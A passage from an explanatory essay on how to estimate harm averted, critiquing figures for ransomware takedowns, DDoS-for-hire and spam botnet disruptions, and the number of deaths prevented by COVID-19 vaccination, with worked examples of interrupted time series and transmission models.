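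The low payments in 2022 have other explanations. Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February disrupted some gangs and drew others into political attacks. Conti, one of the biggest, fell into disarray after its internal chats leaked, and its reported links to Russian intelligence made some victims afraid that paying would violate sanctions. Chainalysis discusses all of this in the same report, yet credits the entire $210.4 million to the Hive operation.

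A week before the FBI revealed the operation, Chainalysis instead attributed much of the fall to victims increasingly refusing to pay (Carrier Management, 2023). Some of those victims presumably had a key from the FBI, which Chainalysis couldn't have known. But the fall from 2021 to 2022 was about $309 million on the figures it had then, and 300 rescued victims could account for most of that only if they would have paid about $500,000 or more each, on average.

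Chainalysis also has a commercial interest in the estimate because it sells tracing services to law enforcement. Its report quotes an FBI official praising the Hive investigation. The estimate could still be right, but an outsider would need the model and the monthly data to check it.

### What happens when the data change

Chainalysis's totals keep growing as it finds more of the addresses that gangs use to collect ransoms. Its figure for 2022 began at $457 million, rose to $567 million a year later, and has since reached $655 million. The estimate of $210.4 million averted uses the version of the data that put 2022 at $567 million.

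If the latest revision raised recorded payments during the infiltration by the same proportion as in the rest of the year, observed payments would be $290.35 million × 655/567, or about $335 million. With the baseline still at $500.7 million, the estimate of averted payments would drop to $165 million. A 16% increase in recorded payments would thus cut the estimate by 21% without any change in the operation itself.

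But the baseline should change too, because Chainalysis built it from payments in the months before and after the operation, and the totals for those months also get revised. A newly discovered address may have collected ransoms before, during and after the infiltration. The last column below shows the result of scaling the baseline by the same proportion.

| Chainalysis's total for 2022 | Payments during the operation | Averted, baseline fixed | Averted, baseline scaled too |
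|---|---|---|---|
| $457 million | $234 million | $267 million | $170 million |
| $567 million | $290 million | $210 million | $210 million |
| $655 million | $335 million | $165 million | $243 million |

The same revision lowers the estimate in one column and raises it in the other. With the latest data, the averted sum stays at $210 million only if the baseline rises by 9%.

Nobody outside Chainalysis can tell how far it would rise, because the company revises different years by different amounts. Chainalysis raised its 2021 total by 27% within a year, from $602 million to $765.6 million, according to Schneier's *Ransomware Payments Are Down*. Its 2024 total rose by only about 10% in the first year, from $813 million to $892 million, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*.

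The safe procedure is to download the data for all the months on the same day and rerun the whole model. Even then, the most recent months will be the least complete, because investigators have had less time to find the addresses. An analyst who compares the months just after a police operation with the year before it will therefore tend to find a fall in payments even if the operation had no effect.

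### No More Ransom

No More Ransom is a website where victims can download free decryption tools. Europol, the Dutch police and two security companies launched it in 2016, and its partners have regularly announced how much money it has kept from criminals.

| Year | Reported as helped | Reported savings | Savings for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 28,000 devices | £6.5 million | £232 |
| 2019 | 200,000 victims | $108 million | $540 |
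| 2021 | 6 million victims | almost €1 billion | about €165 |

The first row comes from ITPro's *No More Ransom saves ransomware victims £6.5 million*, the second from Europol's *No More Ransom* (2019) and the third from EU Reporter's *Fight against ransomware* (2021).

The number of victims grew thirtyfold in two years, and at least part of that growth seems to come from a change in what was counted. eu-LISA (2022), an EU agency that partners with the project, said that over 10 million people had downloaded the tools but only about 1.5 million had decrypted their devices. So the 6 million people "helped" a year earlier can't all have recovered their files, and that number probably refers to downloads.

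If 15% of those 6 million succeeded, as in the 2022 figures, the savings come to roughly €1,100 per successful decryption. ITPro's *Europol's free ransomware decryption tools save businesses £88m* (2019) implies a similar figure of $1,250 for the GandCrab strain, where 40,000 decryptions supposedly kept $50 million from criminals. Both figures would fit a calculation that multiplies the number of decryptions by a typical ransom, which again assumes that everyone would have paid.

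That assumption is even less plausible here than for Hive. A free tool often comes out months after an attack, when the people who still need it are mostly those who decided not to pay. If only 30% of them would have paid in the end, the billion-euro estimate falls to about €300 million. The others gained whatever their files were worth to them, which is less than the ransom for those who refused because the files weren't worth it, but may be more for those who couldn't afford to pay.

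An easy way to improve such estimates is to ask victims whether they had been planning to pay, and how much. The website could ask people who download a tool, and FBI agents could have asked the many Hive victims they talked through using their keys. The answers would be imperfect, since people may not know whether they would have paid a criminal or may not want to admit it, but they would be better than assuming that everyone would have paid.

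## Estimating the effect from what changed after a takedown

A count of rescued victims leaves out people the criminals would have gone on to attack without the takedown. An analyst can include them by projecting the earlier trend past the takedown and comparing it with what happened, a method called interrupted time series analysis. This doesn't require a list of victims, but its accuracy depends on the projection.

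### How an interrupted time series works

The analyst first picks a regular count, such as attacks per week, that was recorded in the same way for a long time before the takedown. Several years of data are best because crime varies by season. She then fits a line to the weeks before the takedown to estimate how fast the count was growing and how far each month usually sits above or below the trend. She extends that line past the takedown to get the baseline, subtracts the observed count from it each week, and adds up the differences until the gap closes.

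In practice, she would usually fit the weeks before and after the takedown together:

Y(t) = b0 + b1 × t + b2 × D(t) + b3 × D(t) × (t − T) + S(t) + e(t)

Y(t) is the count in week t, and T is the week of the takedown. D(t) is 0 before the takedown and 1 from then on. b0 is the starting level, and b1 is the weekly growth before the takedown. The level term, b2, is the jump or drop at the takedown, and the slope term, b3, is the change in weekly growth afterwards. S(t) adjusts for the season, and e(t) is random variation.

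Suppose there were 40,000 attacks in the last week before a takedown, the number was growing by 1,000 a week, and a school holiday normally adds 5,000 in each of the next two weeks. If b2 is −15,000 and b3 is +3,000, then (ignoring random variation) the count goes like this:

| Week | Trend | Baseline, with holiday | Observed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41,000 | 46,000 | 31,000 | 15,000 |
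| 2 | 42,000 | 47,000 | 35,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 43,000 | 43,000 | 34,000 | 9,000 |
| 4 | 44,000 | 44,000 | 38,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 42,000 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 46,000 | 46,000 | 46,000 | 0 |

The takedown averted 45,000 attacks. Comparing each of the six weeks with the 40,000 attacks just before the takedown would give 14,000, because it ignores both the growth and the holiday. If attacks then ran above the baseline for a while, perhaps because customers were catching up, the analyst should keep counting and subtract the excess.

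But this equation can predict a negative number of attacks, and it implies that a takedown removes as many attacks in a quiet month as in a busy one. Assuming that a takedown removes a certain percentage of attacks is usually more realistic, so analysts model the logarithm of the expected count. A level term of −0.4, for example, then means that the count falls to e^−0.4, or 67%, of what it would have been.

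They also need to allow for large random swings. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson, assumes that attacks happen independently, which makes the variance equal to the mean. At 40,000 attacks a week, the typical swing (the standard deviation) would be the square root of 40,000, or 200. Real attack counts vary far more, because one customer may launch dozens of attacks and one broken server may stop thousands. Under a Poisson model, an ordinary dip of 2,000 would look like near-certain proof that a takedown had worked.

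The negative binomial model fixes this by adding a term to the variance. If the mean is m, the variance is m + a × m², where the analyst estimates a from the data. If a is 0.01 and the mean is 40,000 attacks, the typical swing is about 4,000, so a dip of 2,000 would not be unusual.

### The DDoS-for-hire takedowns of 2022 and 2023

Vu and colleagues used this kind of model to study the police campaign against DDoS-for-hire websites, known as booters. In the first wave, on 14 December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, which took about half of the market offline. In the second, on 5 May 2023, they seized 13 more domains.

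No single record captures every DDoS attack, so the researchers used four, each running from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from networks of decoy servers, Hopscotch and AmpPot. Booters often send small requests to badly configured servers and forge the return address, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The decoys pose as such servers and log the requests. The third record consisted of alerts from customers of the network security company NETSCOUT. The fourth came from the booters themselves. Many advertise how many attacks they have carried out, and the researchers copied these figures from 207 sites every Monday.

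The model includes a temporary effect for each wave of takedowns, rather than a permanent one, and different lengths were tested to find the best fit. It also includes a term for Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The table compares the raw falls with the changes implied by the model's coefficients.

| Record | Raw weekly count, first wave | Modelled change, first wave | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
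|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 (−44%) | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 (−50%) | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 (−30%) | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million (−18%) | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

Booters are best known for UDP attacks. Attacks using the other main protocol, TCP, hardly changed in the model, which is some evidence that the fall was related to booters. The effect of the first wave lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no statistically significant effect on any of the four records.

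The last column is a reason to doubt the size of the first wave's effect. Two of the four records show a fall at Christmas 2021 about as large as the one a year later, even though police seized nothing that Christmas. Police time these operations for the holidays because they expect more attacks then, but Vu and colleagues note that declines around Christmas are also common. The two years of data include only two Christmases, which is very little data for estimating the usual change at that time of year. Vu and colleagues accept that their estimate may be an upper bound that includes other causes. Still, the takedown probably had some effect, because all four records fell significantly in 2022 and only two did in 2021.

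"Not significant" also means different things in different records. For the second wave, the Hopscotch data are compatible with anything from a 27% fall in attacks to more than a doubling, so they are almost useless for estimating its effect. The booters' own totals limit the change to at most 9% in either direction, which is much better evidence that the second wave achieved little.

Turning the percentages into a number of averted attacks is harder. If the first wave's effect held at full strength for six weeks, it averted about 105,000 attacks by the Hopscotch figures (39% of 45,000, times six) and about 43 million by the booters' own, which is about 400 times as many. Earlier studies of leaked booter databases found hundreds of thousands of attacks a year, so the booters' figure of 55 million a week looks far too high. An analyst can take the percentage from a study like this, but to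 estimate harm she also needs a reliable count of attacks and the loss per attack.

### Other events at the same time

An interrupted time series attributes everything unusual that happens after a takedown to the takedown. This is a problem in a market where police and courts are always active.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters* (2019), studied earlier actions against booters, using decoy data from June 2016 to April 2019. They fitted the trend and seasons, and added an intervention term wherever attacks fell well below the model. They found five such periods, and each began close to a known event:

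| Event | Average fall | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

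Starting from the dips and then looking for events near them makes the evidence weaker than it seems. There were about a dozen arrests, seizures and court cases in those three years, so a dip that happened by chance would often have landed near one of them. Several other sentencings were not followed by a dip, and the researchers concluded that court cases had no consistent effect.

The last two rows are hard to separate. The eight-week dip that began in late October 2018 lasted until roughly 19 December, when the FBI acted. On these estimates, attacks were about 40% below the expected level just before the seizures and 32% below it afterwards. Someone who compared November with January, even after adjusting for the season, might conclude that the seizures had slightly increased attacks. In the model, the whole 32% counts as an effect of the seizures, which assumes that attacks would otherwise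 have returned to normal that same week. The October dip might have continued without the seizures, and the attack counts alone aren't enough to tell whether it would have.

Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues studied the same seizures in *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction. Collier and colleagues, who found a larger reduction, suggest that the results differ because Kopp's team modelled only October 2018 to January 2019 and so couldn't adjust for seasons. The measured effect would also have been smaller if attacks were already low in November.

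The best remedy is a comparison group that experienced the same outside events but not the intervention. Collier and colleagues used one to study a campaign by the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA). From late December 2017 to June 2018, the agency bought Google adverts, shown only in the UK, that warned people searching for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Gamers mostly attack others in their own country or time zone, so they compared attacks on British targets with attacks on American ones, scaling both counts to equal 100 in June 2016.

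| Slope of the trend | 2017 | During the adverts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the UK | 3.2 | −0.1 | −3.3 |
| Attacks on the US | 5.3 | 6.8 | +1.5 |

If the British slope had changed as the American one did, it would have been 4.7 instead of −0.1, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 4.8 in the slope. Anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new attack tool, cancels out.

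A comparison between countries does not rule out events that affected only the UK. A British court sentenced a man over vDOS on 19 December 2017, just before the adverts began. But the fall in UK attacks that Collier and colleagues linked to the sentencing lasted three weeks, too short to explain a six-month flat trend. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and their apparent effect vanished shortly after they stopped. That is consistent with the adverts having caused the flat trend, but it also means the NCA would have had to keep paying for them to maintain the effect.

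### Where the attacks went

An analyst who counts only the activity of the service that police shut down will nearly always find a large effect. Visits to the booter domains seized in December 2022 fell by 80 to 90% within two weeks, but total attacks recovered in about six weeks. The models above count attacks from all booters together, so the estimated effect is smaller when customers move to a rival.

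Customers could switch to many other booters. Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The returning sites drew few visitors, so most of the recovery presumably came from other booters. The two largest, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new small ones appeared. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also tried at least one other, which suggests that many customers already knew of an alternative.

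Even a count of the whole market can miss displacement if criminals move to a method it doesn't detect. After the FBI's 2018 seizures, the number of attacks on the decoys levelled off, but from March 2019 the booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues believe that booters were switching to botnets that send traffic straight to the victim, which the decoys cannot detect. An analyst with only the decoy data might have kept crediting the FBI with averting attacks that were still happening.

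Retaliation is a related problem. Dutch police led the operation against Webstresser, and attacks on the Netherlands then rose by 146% for about four weeks while attacks on several other countries fell. The worldwide fall of 21% is an average of the Dutch rise and the falls elsewhere.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data* (2015), found that takedowns of botnets that send spam had mixed effects across countries. Their data came from a spam trap, an internet domain with email addresses that nobody had used or published, so every message it received was unwanted. It received 127 billion messages over ten years. They traced the senders to 260 internet providers in 60 countries and calculated what share of each provider's customers were sending spam.

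Their model predicts the share in a given week mainly from the previous week's share, with small adjustments for factors such as national income. It adds a separate term for each week after a takedown, so the estimated effect can grow, shrink or reverse from week to week. A single term for the whole period after the takedown would not allow this.

They tested 12 interventions. Six reduced spam in the first week, but only three still showed a reduction after six weeks:

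| Botnet | First week | After six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Bredolab (2010) | −12% | −17% |
| Rustock (2011) | −20% | −14% |
| Waledac (2010) | not significant | −4% |
| McColo (2008), a host used by several botnets | −17% | +45% |
| Grum (2012) | −11% | +49% |
| Virut (2013) | −22% | +114% |

In the other six cases, which the table leaves out, spam was between 6% and 35% higher after six weeks. *Marked for Disruption*, the study of malware delivery mentioned earlier, summarizes these results as a minimal effect after six weeks. Edwards and colleagues did find no further significant changes after that point, but the changes up to then were often large and were mostly increases in spam.

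It's hard to believe that disrupting Virut doubled the world's spam. Spam levels are erratic, and one Pakistani provider's rose more than 800-fold in a week. The researchers also set every statistically insignificant weekly effect to zero before adding them up, which removes small effects and keeps large ones, some of which will be flukes. The signs in the last column are probably more informative than the sizes. That column gives the difference in the level of spam at the end of the six weeks, not the total amount of spam a takedown averted during them.

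The two most successful takedowns, Bredolab and Rustock, were the ones in which police physically seized servers. The seizures could explain their success, but so could the timing. The takedowns came in October 2010 and March 2011, one before and one after spam began a long decline, which Edwards and colleagues think better filters may have caused.

Changes in spam after a takedown also varied by place. Six weeks after the Grum takedown, the share of customers sending spam had fallen in South America but risen in the rest of the world. After the McColo takedown, it fell in Belarus and rose in Romania, Hungary and Russia. Edwards and colleagues suggest that botnets may move to new regions when they lose machines in old ones, but this is a guess, since random variation would also produce differences between places.

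Observing displacement more directly requires following a particular group of criminals. *Marked for Disruption* tracked Dridex, Dorkbot and Upatre, three malware operations that authorities acted against in late 2015. It used records of 81.5 million downloads by users of Symantec's security software, collected one day a week for a year. Each record identified the file, the server it came from and the program that downloaded it, so the researchers could see when an operation moved to new servers or began spreading through other malware. They also found that Dridex was installing competing malware.

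This kind of data is good for explaining why an effect faded, but it can't provide much of a baseline. The records start on 1 October 2015, after the first action against Dridex and only seven weeks before Russian police raided the group behind Upatre. Seven weekly samples are too few to estimate a trend, let alone a seasonal pattern.

### Striking at the peak

Police prefer to go after criminals who are doing a lot of damage, which biases estimates of what they achieve. Suppose a ransomware gang has 20 victims in an average month, but anywhere between 10 and 30 in a particular one. Police are most likely to notice it after a month with 30. The next month would probably be closer to 20 whatever the police did. If it had 20, comparing the two months would suggest that they had averted ten attacks, even if they had no effect.

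Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues confirmed in *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024) that authorities choose targets in this way. They collected the names of 12,250 victims of 134 ransomware groups from leak pages, where the groups publish data stolen from organizations that won't pay. Groups with more victims, and with more large companies among them, were more likely to face arrests, sanctions, seizures or the release of a free decryption tool.

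The researchers found 29 such interventions, but in 12 cases the group had already stopped or changed its name. After the other 17, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. The researchers conclude that interventions have a significant effect, because seven out of 17 is significantly more than zero.

But ransomware groups often close without police action, so zero is the wrong baseline. In the 12 excluded cases, the group had stopped or rebranded before the intervention, though some had faced an earlier one. Meurs and colleagues also cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted only 70 days in 2022. If each of the 17 groups had a one-in-four chance of stopping anyway, seven or more would stop by chance about one time in nine, so seven stopping would not be strong evidence of an effect. To find the real share, the researchers would need a set of equally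 active groups that police left alone over the same months.

The result also depends on what counts as stopping. Hive is among the seven, but its operators said they had sold their malware to another group, Hunters International. The researchers treated this as a sale rather than a rebrand. Hunters International carried out 4.5% of ransomware attacks outside the United States in 2024, the fourth-largest share, according to CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a summary from a U.S. intelligence office.

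For the groups that continued, Meurs and colleagues compared the number of victims before and after. It fell in six of nine comparisons, but the average fall was not statistically significant, and the periods they compared differ greatly in length. LockBit, the largest group, is an extreme example. In February 2024, authorities from several countries seized its servers and released a decryption tool in Operation Cronos. LockBit 3.0 had 1,574 victims before the operation and 19 after it, a fall of 99%, but the second count covers only about two weeks because the data end on 4 March.

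The same dataset allows a fairer comparison, because it also records the number of victims at the time of an arrest in June 2023. LockBit 3.0 had 902 victims then and added 672 in the eight months before the operation, or about 19 a week. In the two weeks after the operation, it added about ten a week. The fall was therefore closer to half than to 99%, and two weeks is too short to tell whether it lasted.

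Another weakness of leak pages as a measure of harm is that they mostly list victims who refused to pay. If a takedown encourages more victims to refuse, the number of names can rise even while the criminals earn less.

Peaks are less of a problem for the booter studies, which count attacks across the whole market, so one busy service returning to normal makes less difference to the total. But police can also choose to act when the whole market is busy. The spam model has little protection against peaks because it predicts that each week's level will be almost the same as the previous week's. If a spike ends naturally just after a takedown, the model's estimate of the takedown's effect will include that natural drop.

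### From 77% to 15%

The CTIIC summary claims that international law enforcement slowed the growth in ransomware attacks to 15% in 2024, from 77% in 2023. It counted 2,593 attacks in 2022, 4,591 in 2023 and 5,289 in 2024. It gives no baseline model, so a reader who wants to know how many attacks the police averted has to supply one:

| Assumption about 2024 without police action | Expected attacks | Attacks averted |
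|---|---|---|
| Attacks grow by another 77% | about 8,130 | about 2,840 |
| Attacks rise by 1,998, as in 2023 | 6,589 | 1,300 |
| Attacks stay at the 2023 level | 4,591 | −698 |

CTIIC's wording suggests the first row, but there is little reason to expect two consecutive years of such rapid growth. The summary calls the growth in 2023 historic. Part of the 77% was also probably a recovery, because the war in Ukraine and the collapse of Conti had disrupted several gangs the year before. If so, growth would have slowed in 2024 even without Operation Cronos.

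Three annual totals can't show whether the slowdown began when the police acted. CTIIC's sources collect data from leak sites every day, so analysts could fit a weekly model to the period before February 2024 and check whether later data depart from it. They would still have to separate the effects of several operations, because authorities acted against LockBit again in May and October, against the Dispossessor group in August and against 47 cryptocurrency exchanges in September.

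The summary suggests a good deal of displacement. After Operation Cronos, criminals moved to other ransomware such as Akira and Play, or created new variants. Use of one variant, RansomHub, grew by 66% in the second half of 2024, and total attacks rose towards the end of the year. LockBit still had the largest share of attacks outside the United States in 2024, at 13%, although some of those will have come before the operation. The police may still have averted many attacks, but this evidence makes the 2,840 in the top row look too high.

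Operation Endgame would be difficult to evaluate for similar reasons, because police have acted in repeated rounds. If a new round starts before the effect of the previous one has worn off, an analyst can estimate only their combined effect. Edwards and colleagues had to estimate a combined effect whenever two botnet takedowns came within six weeks of each other.

### Where an experiment is possible

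A randomized experiment would account for both peaks and outside events, because they would affect the treated and untreated groups alike. Nobody can run such an experiment on a single takedown, but defenders can run one when they act on many separate people or machines, for example by sending notices to the owners of infected devices.

Suppose an internet provider finds 2,000 customers with infected devices, picks 1,000 at random to notify at once, and notifies the others two weeks later. If 800 customers in the first group have clean devices after those two weeks, and 600 in the second group do too because they restarted or replaced theirs, the notices account for only about 200 of the 800. The comparison delays help for half the customers by only two weeks, although even that may be too long if the devices are attacking a hospital.

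Police could also randomize the timing of larger operations. Meurs and colleagues recommend that police vary and randomize their interventions to make it harder for ransomware groups to adapt. This would also help with evaluation. If police prepared several seizures and chose each date at random from the following three months, the seizures would no longer fall mostly at peaks or at Christmas, and weeks without a seizure would be a fair comparison for weeks with one. The drawback is that some services would stay up a few weeks longer than necessary.

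## Simulating a world without vaccines

Vaccine developers routinely run randomized trials, which measure how much a vaccine lowers the risk to each person who gets it. Trials can't measure how many deaths a whole country avoided, because that also depends on how far the disease would have spread without the vaccine. Some researchers estimate the deaths avoided by multiplying the number of people vaccinated by how much the vaccine lowered each person's risk. Others simulate the epidemic on a computer with and without the vaccine.

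Estimates of the deaths that COVID-19 vaccines averted worldwide vary widely, from about 2.5 million over four years to almost 20 million in the first year.

### Multiplying people by risk

The simpler approach, known as the direct method, uses this formula:

averted deaths = N × a × f × e

N is the number of people vaccinated, and a is the share of them who would have caught the disease during the period without the vaccine. The fatality rate, f, is the share of infected people who die, and e is the vaccine's effectiveness, the percentage by which it cuts the risk of death. Suppose a country vaccinates a million people over 70. Without the vaccine, 20% of them would have caught COVID-19 in the following year and 3% of those infected, or 6,000 people, would have died. If the vaccine is 80% effective, it averts 4,800 of those deaths. The analyst repeats this calculation for each age group,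 because the risk of death rises steeply with age, and for each period, because new variants and fading immunity change e.

The hardest number to find is a, because it belongs to the counterfactual. Savinkina, Weinberger and colleagues (2024), in *Estimated Deaths Averted in Adults by COVID-19 Vaccination*, avoid it by working backwards from the deaths that did occur. If a share p of a group has had the vaccine, the deaths on record, D, are what remains of the counterfactual deaths, D0, after the vaccine has removed a fraction p × e of them. So D = D0 × (1 − p × e), and therefore:

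D0 = D / (1 − p × e)

The full version has a separate p and e for people with one dose, two doses and a booster, and scales D up to allow for deaths that nobody recorded as COVID-19. Savinkina and colleagues applied it to adults in 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries, from the start of vaccination to May 2022. These countries reported 1.05 million deaths, which the researchers raised to 1.49 million. They estimated that 2.67 million adults would have died without vaccines, so vaccination averted 1.18 million deaths.

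This version is very sensitive to e. The table uses the study's low, medium and high values of e for two doses in people over 60, and assumes 1,000 deaths in a month in a group where 80% have had both doses.

| Effectiveness against death | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% | 1,959 | 959 |
| 80.1% | 2,784 | 1,784 |
| 93.6% | 3,981 | 2,981 |

Raising e by about half, from the first row to the last, triples the deaths averted. In the real study, the total ranged from 610,000 to 2.62 million depending on the effectiveness assumed. The range is wide because the countries used many different vaccines and didn't publish who had received which.

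Ferreira, Marquitti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, estimated the vaccines' effect in Brazil from death records. They assumed that without vaccination, deaths among people over 60 would have stayed in proportion to deaths among people in their twenties, who were among the last to be vaccinated. As older people got their second doses, their deaths fell relative to the younger group's, much as attacks on Britain fell relative to attacks on America during the police adverts about DDoS-for-hire sites. They estimated that vaccines averted 58,644 deaths among over-60s between January and August 2021, with a 95% interval of 53,785 to 63,952. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out any protection vaccinated people gave to others.

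That omission can be large. Suppose 100 people start an outbreak in a big city and each infected person infects two others. After five rounds of infection, 6,300 people have caught the disease. If half the city had been given a perfect vaccine beforehand, each infected person would infect one other on average, so 600 people would catch it and the vaccine would have averted 5,700 infections. But an analyst who works backwards from the 600, with p at 50% and e at 100%, would estimate 1,200 infections without the vaccine, and so only 600 averted.

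### Rerunning the epidemic

A transmission model can count those other 5,100 infections, because it simulates how people infect each other. The best-known example is by Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. It covers 185 countries and territories from 8 December 2020, the day of the first vaccination outside a trial, to 8 December 2021. The researchers left out China, partly because its huge population would have had so much influence on the total. For each country, they took the following steps:

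1. Divide the population by age, and into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. Recovered people can become susceptible again.
2. Add the vaccine doses the country gave, assuming that health workers and others at high risk came first, followed by everyone else from oldest to youngest.
3. Find the level of transmission that makes the deaths in the model match the deaths in the country. This level, called Rt, is the number of people an infected person would infect if nobody were immune. It changes over time, falling when people stay at home and rising when they go out again.
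4. Remove the vaccine, leave Rt exactly as it was, and run the model again.
5. Subtract the deaths with the vaccine from the deaths without it.

They did this 100 times for each country, each time with different plausible values of Rt and vaccine effectiveness. The spread of the results gives a 95% credible interval, a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true number if the model's other assumptions are right.

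The model needs more detail about the vaccine than a direct estimate does, because a vaccine can prevent infection, make an infection milder, or make an infected person less contagious. In a similar model of Italy, Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomy of the first six months of COVID-19 vaccination campaign in Italy*, combine the first two effects like this:

total protection against death = 1 − (1 − protection against infection) × (1 − protection against death once infected)

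In the model, two doses of the Pfizer vaccine give 90% protection against infection with the original virus and 95% total protection against death. Vaccinated people who still catch the virus are therefore half as likely to die as they would have been without the vaccine, since 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. They are also 40% less infectious.

Watson and colleagues ran their analysis twice, first using the deaths that governments reported as COVID-19 and then using excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes minus the number expected in a normal year. Excess deaths include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths, but also some deaths from other causes. For countries that had not published excess deaths, the researchers used estimates from a model first produced by *The Economist*.

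| | Using reported deaths | Using excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without vaccines | 18.1 million | 31.4 million |
| Deaths averted | 14.4 million | 19.8 million |
| 95% credible interval | 13.7 to 15.9 million | 19.1 to 20.4 million |
| Share of deaths averted | 79% | 63% |
| Deaths averted in low-income countries | 20,380 | 180,300 |

The choice of data matters most in low-income countries, where many deaths go unregistered. There, the estimate based on excess deaths is about nine times as high as the one based on reported deaths. But the excess-death data may also be wrong, because in Iraq and Sudan the model ran out of susceptible people before it could reproduce the number of deaths in recent waves.

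The two credible intervals don't overlap, although both are for the number of deaths that vaccines averted in the same year. So neither interval can include all the uncertainty. At a minimum, they leave out uncertainty about which deaths to count.

### Why another study found 2.5 million

In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025) reached a much lower total. They divided the world's population by age, by whether people lived in care homes, and by whether they were first vaccinated before or after an infection. One of them, quoted by Medical Dialogues, explained that they then estimated how many people died and compared this with how many would have died without vaccines. Their main estimate was that vaccination averted 2.533 million deaths up to October 2024, or one for every 5,400 doses. Changing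 the assumptions gave a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million.

This study covers almost four years and Watson's covers one, so comparing their totals understates the disagreement. According to the 2024 preprint by Ioannidis and colleagues, 57% of the averted deaths came after the arrival of Omicron, a variant that spread around the world from late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million averted deaths before Omicron, a period that roughly matches Watson's year. Watson's two totals are 13 and 18 times as large. Some of Ioannidis's alternative calculations place more of the averted deaths before Omicron. But even if all 4.0 million in his highest estimate were averted in that period, Watson's lower total would still be more than three times as large.

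*Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026), which Watson co-authored, discusses why his figures are higher than those of other global studies. The main reasons it gives are that his model uses excess deaths and includes indirect protection, the benefit to people who would otherwise have caught the virus from somebody else.

These two choices explain only a small part of the gap with Ioannidis. Using reported deaths lowers the estimate from 19.8 million deaths averted to 14.4 million. Watson and colleagues also simulated a vaccine that protected only the people who received it, and this direct protection accounted for 15.5 million of the 19.8 million. If the share was similar with reported deaths, removing indirect protection leaves about 11 million, which is still ten times Ioannidis's 1.1 million.

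Vaccine effectiveness can't explain much of the rest. If one team assumed 95% and the other 50%, their results would differ by less than a factor of two. Effectiveness is hard to estimate over four years because immunity fades and people get boosters, though fading matters less before Omicron, when most vaccinations were recent. Sah, Vilches and colleagues (2022) included both fading immunity and boosters in their model of the United States, in *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden*. Ioannidis and colleagues conceded that the mixture of vaccines, doses and policies could cause "substantial uncertainty and bias", according to a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital (2025).

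Because the number of people vaccinated is on record, most of the gap must come from a, the number of people who would have caught the virus, and f, the share of them who would have died.

Watson's model produces an enormous epidemic when it simulates a world without vaccines. Benjamin and colleagues reused its results and calculated that vaccines averted 1.5 billion infections within the year, about one for every four people in the countries they covered. Many of those infections occur in simulated waves that never happened in reality. The model's figure for direct protection is also so high because it includes the protection that vaccinated people would have had in those waves, as well as in the real ones.

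In Watson's run with reported deaths, about 3.7 million people died during the year. To get from 3.7 million to 18.1 million with the backwards formula, p × e would have to average about 0.8, but only 45.5% of the world's population had received two doses by the end of the year. Applying the formula separately to each country and age group would give a higher total than using worldwide averages, but probably still less than 18.1 million.

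Both methods depend on the fatality rate, f. In a direct estimate, halving f halves the estimated deaths averted. The link is less simple in a transmission model, because a lower fatality rate means that more people must already have been infected to account for the recorded deaths, which leaves fewer people to infect. Watson and colleagues also found that higher fatality rates increase the estimated deaths averted. They assumed that infected people of the same age faced the same risk of death in every country, which may understate the risk in places with weak hospitals.

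The period a study covers also affects its estimate. If a vaccine saved someone in 2021 and he died of COVID-19 in 2022, he still counts as saved in Watson's total, but a study that runs to 2024 can in principle leave him out. Natural immunity also built up over time. Benjamin and colleagues note that in many poorer countries, much of the population had already been infected by the time vaccines became widely available, so later doses could prevent less harm.

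Ioannidis described the earlier figures as "based on 2021 speculations" in an interview republished by EATG, an HIV treatment group. His co-author Stefania Boccia said in a news release, quoted by HealthDay, that their estimates were much more conservative but still showed an important overall benefit. Benjamin and colleagues reply that most of the lower estimates come from static models, which can't represent transmission and so miss part of the effect of vaccines.

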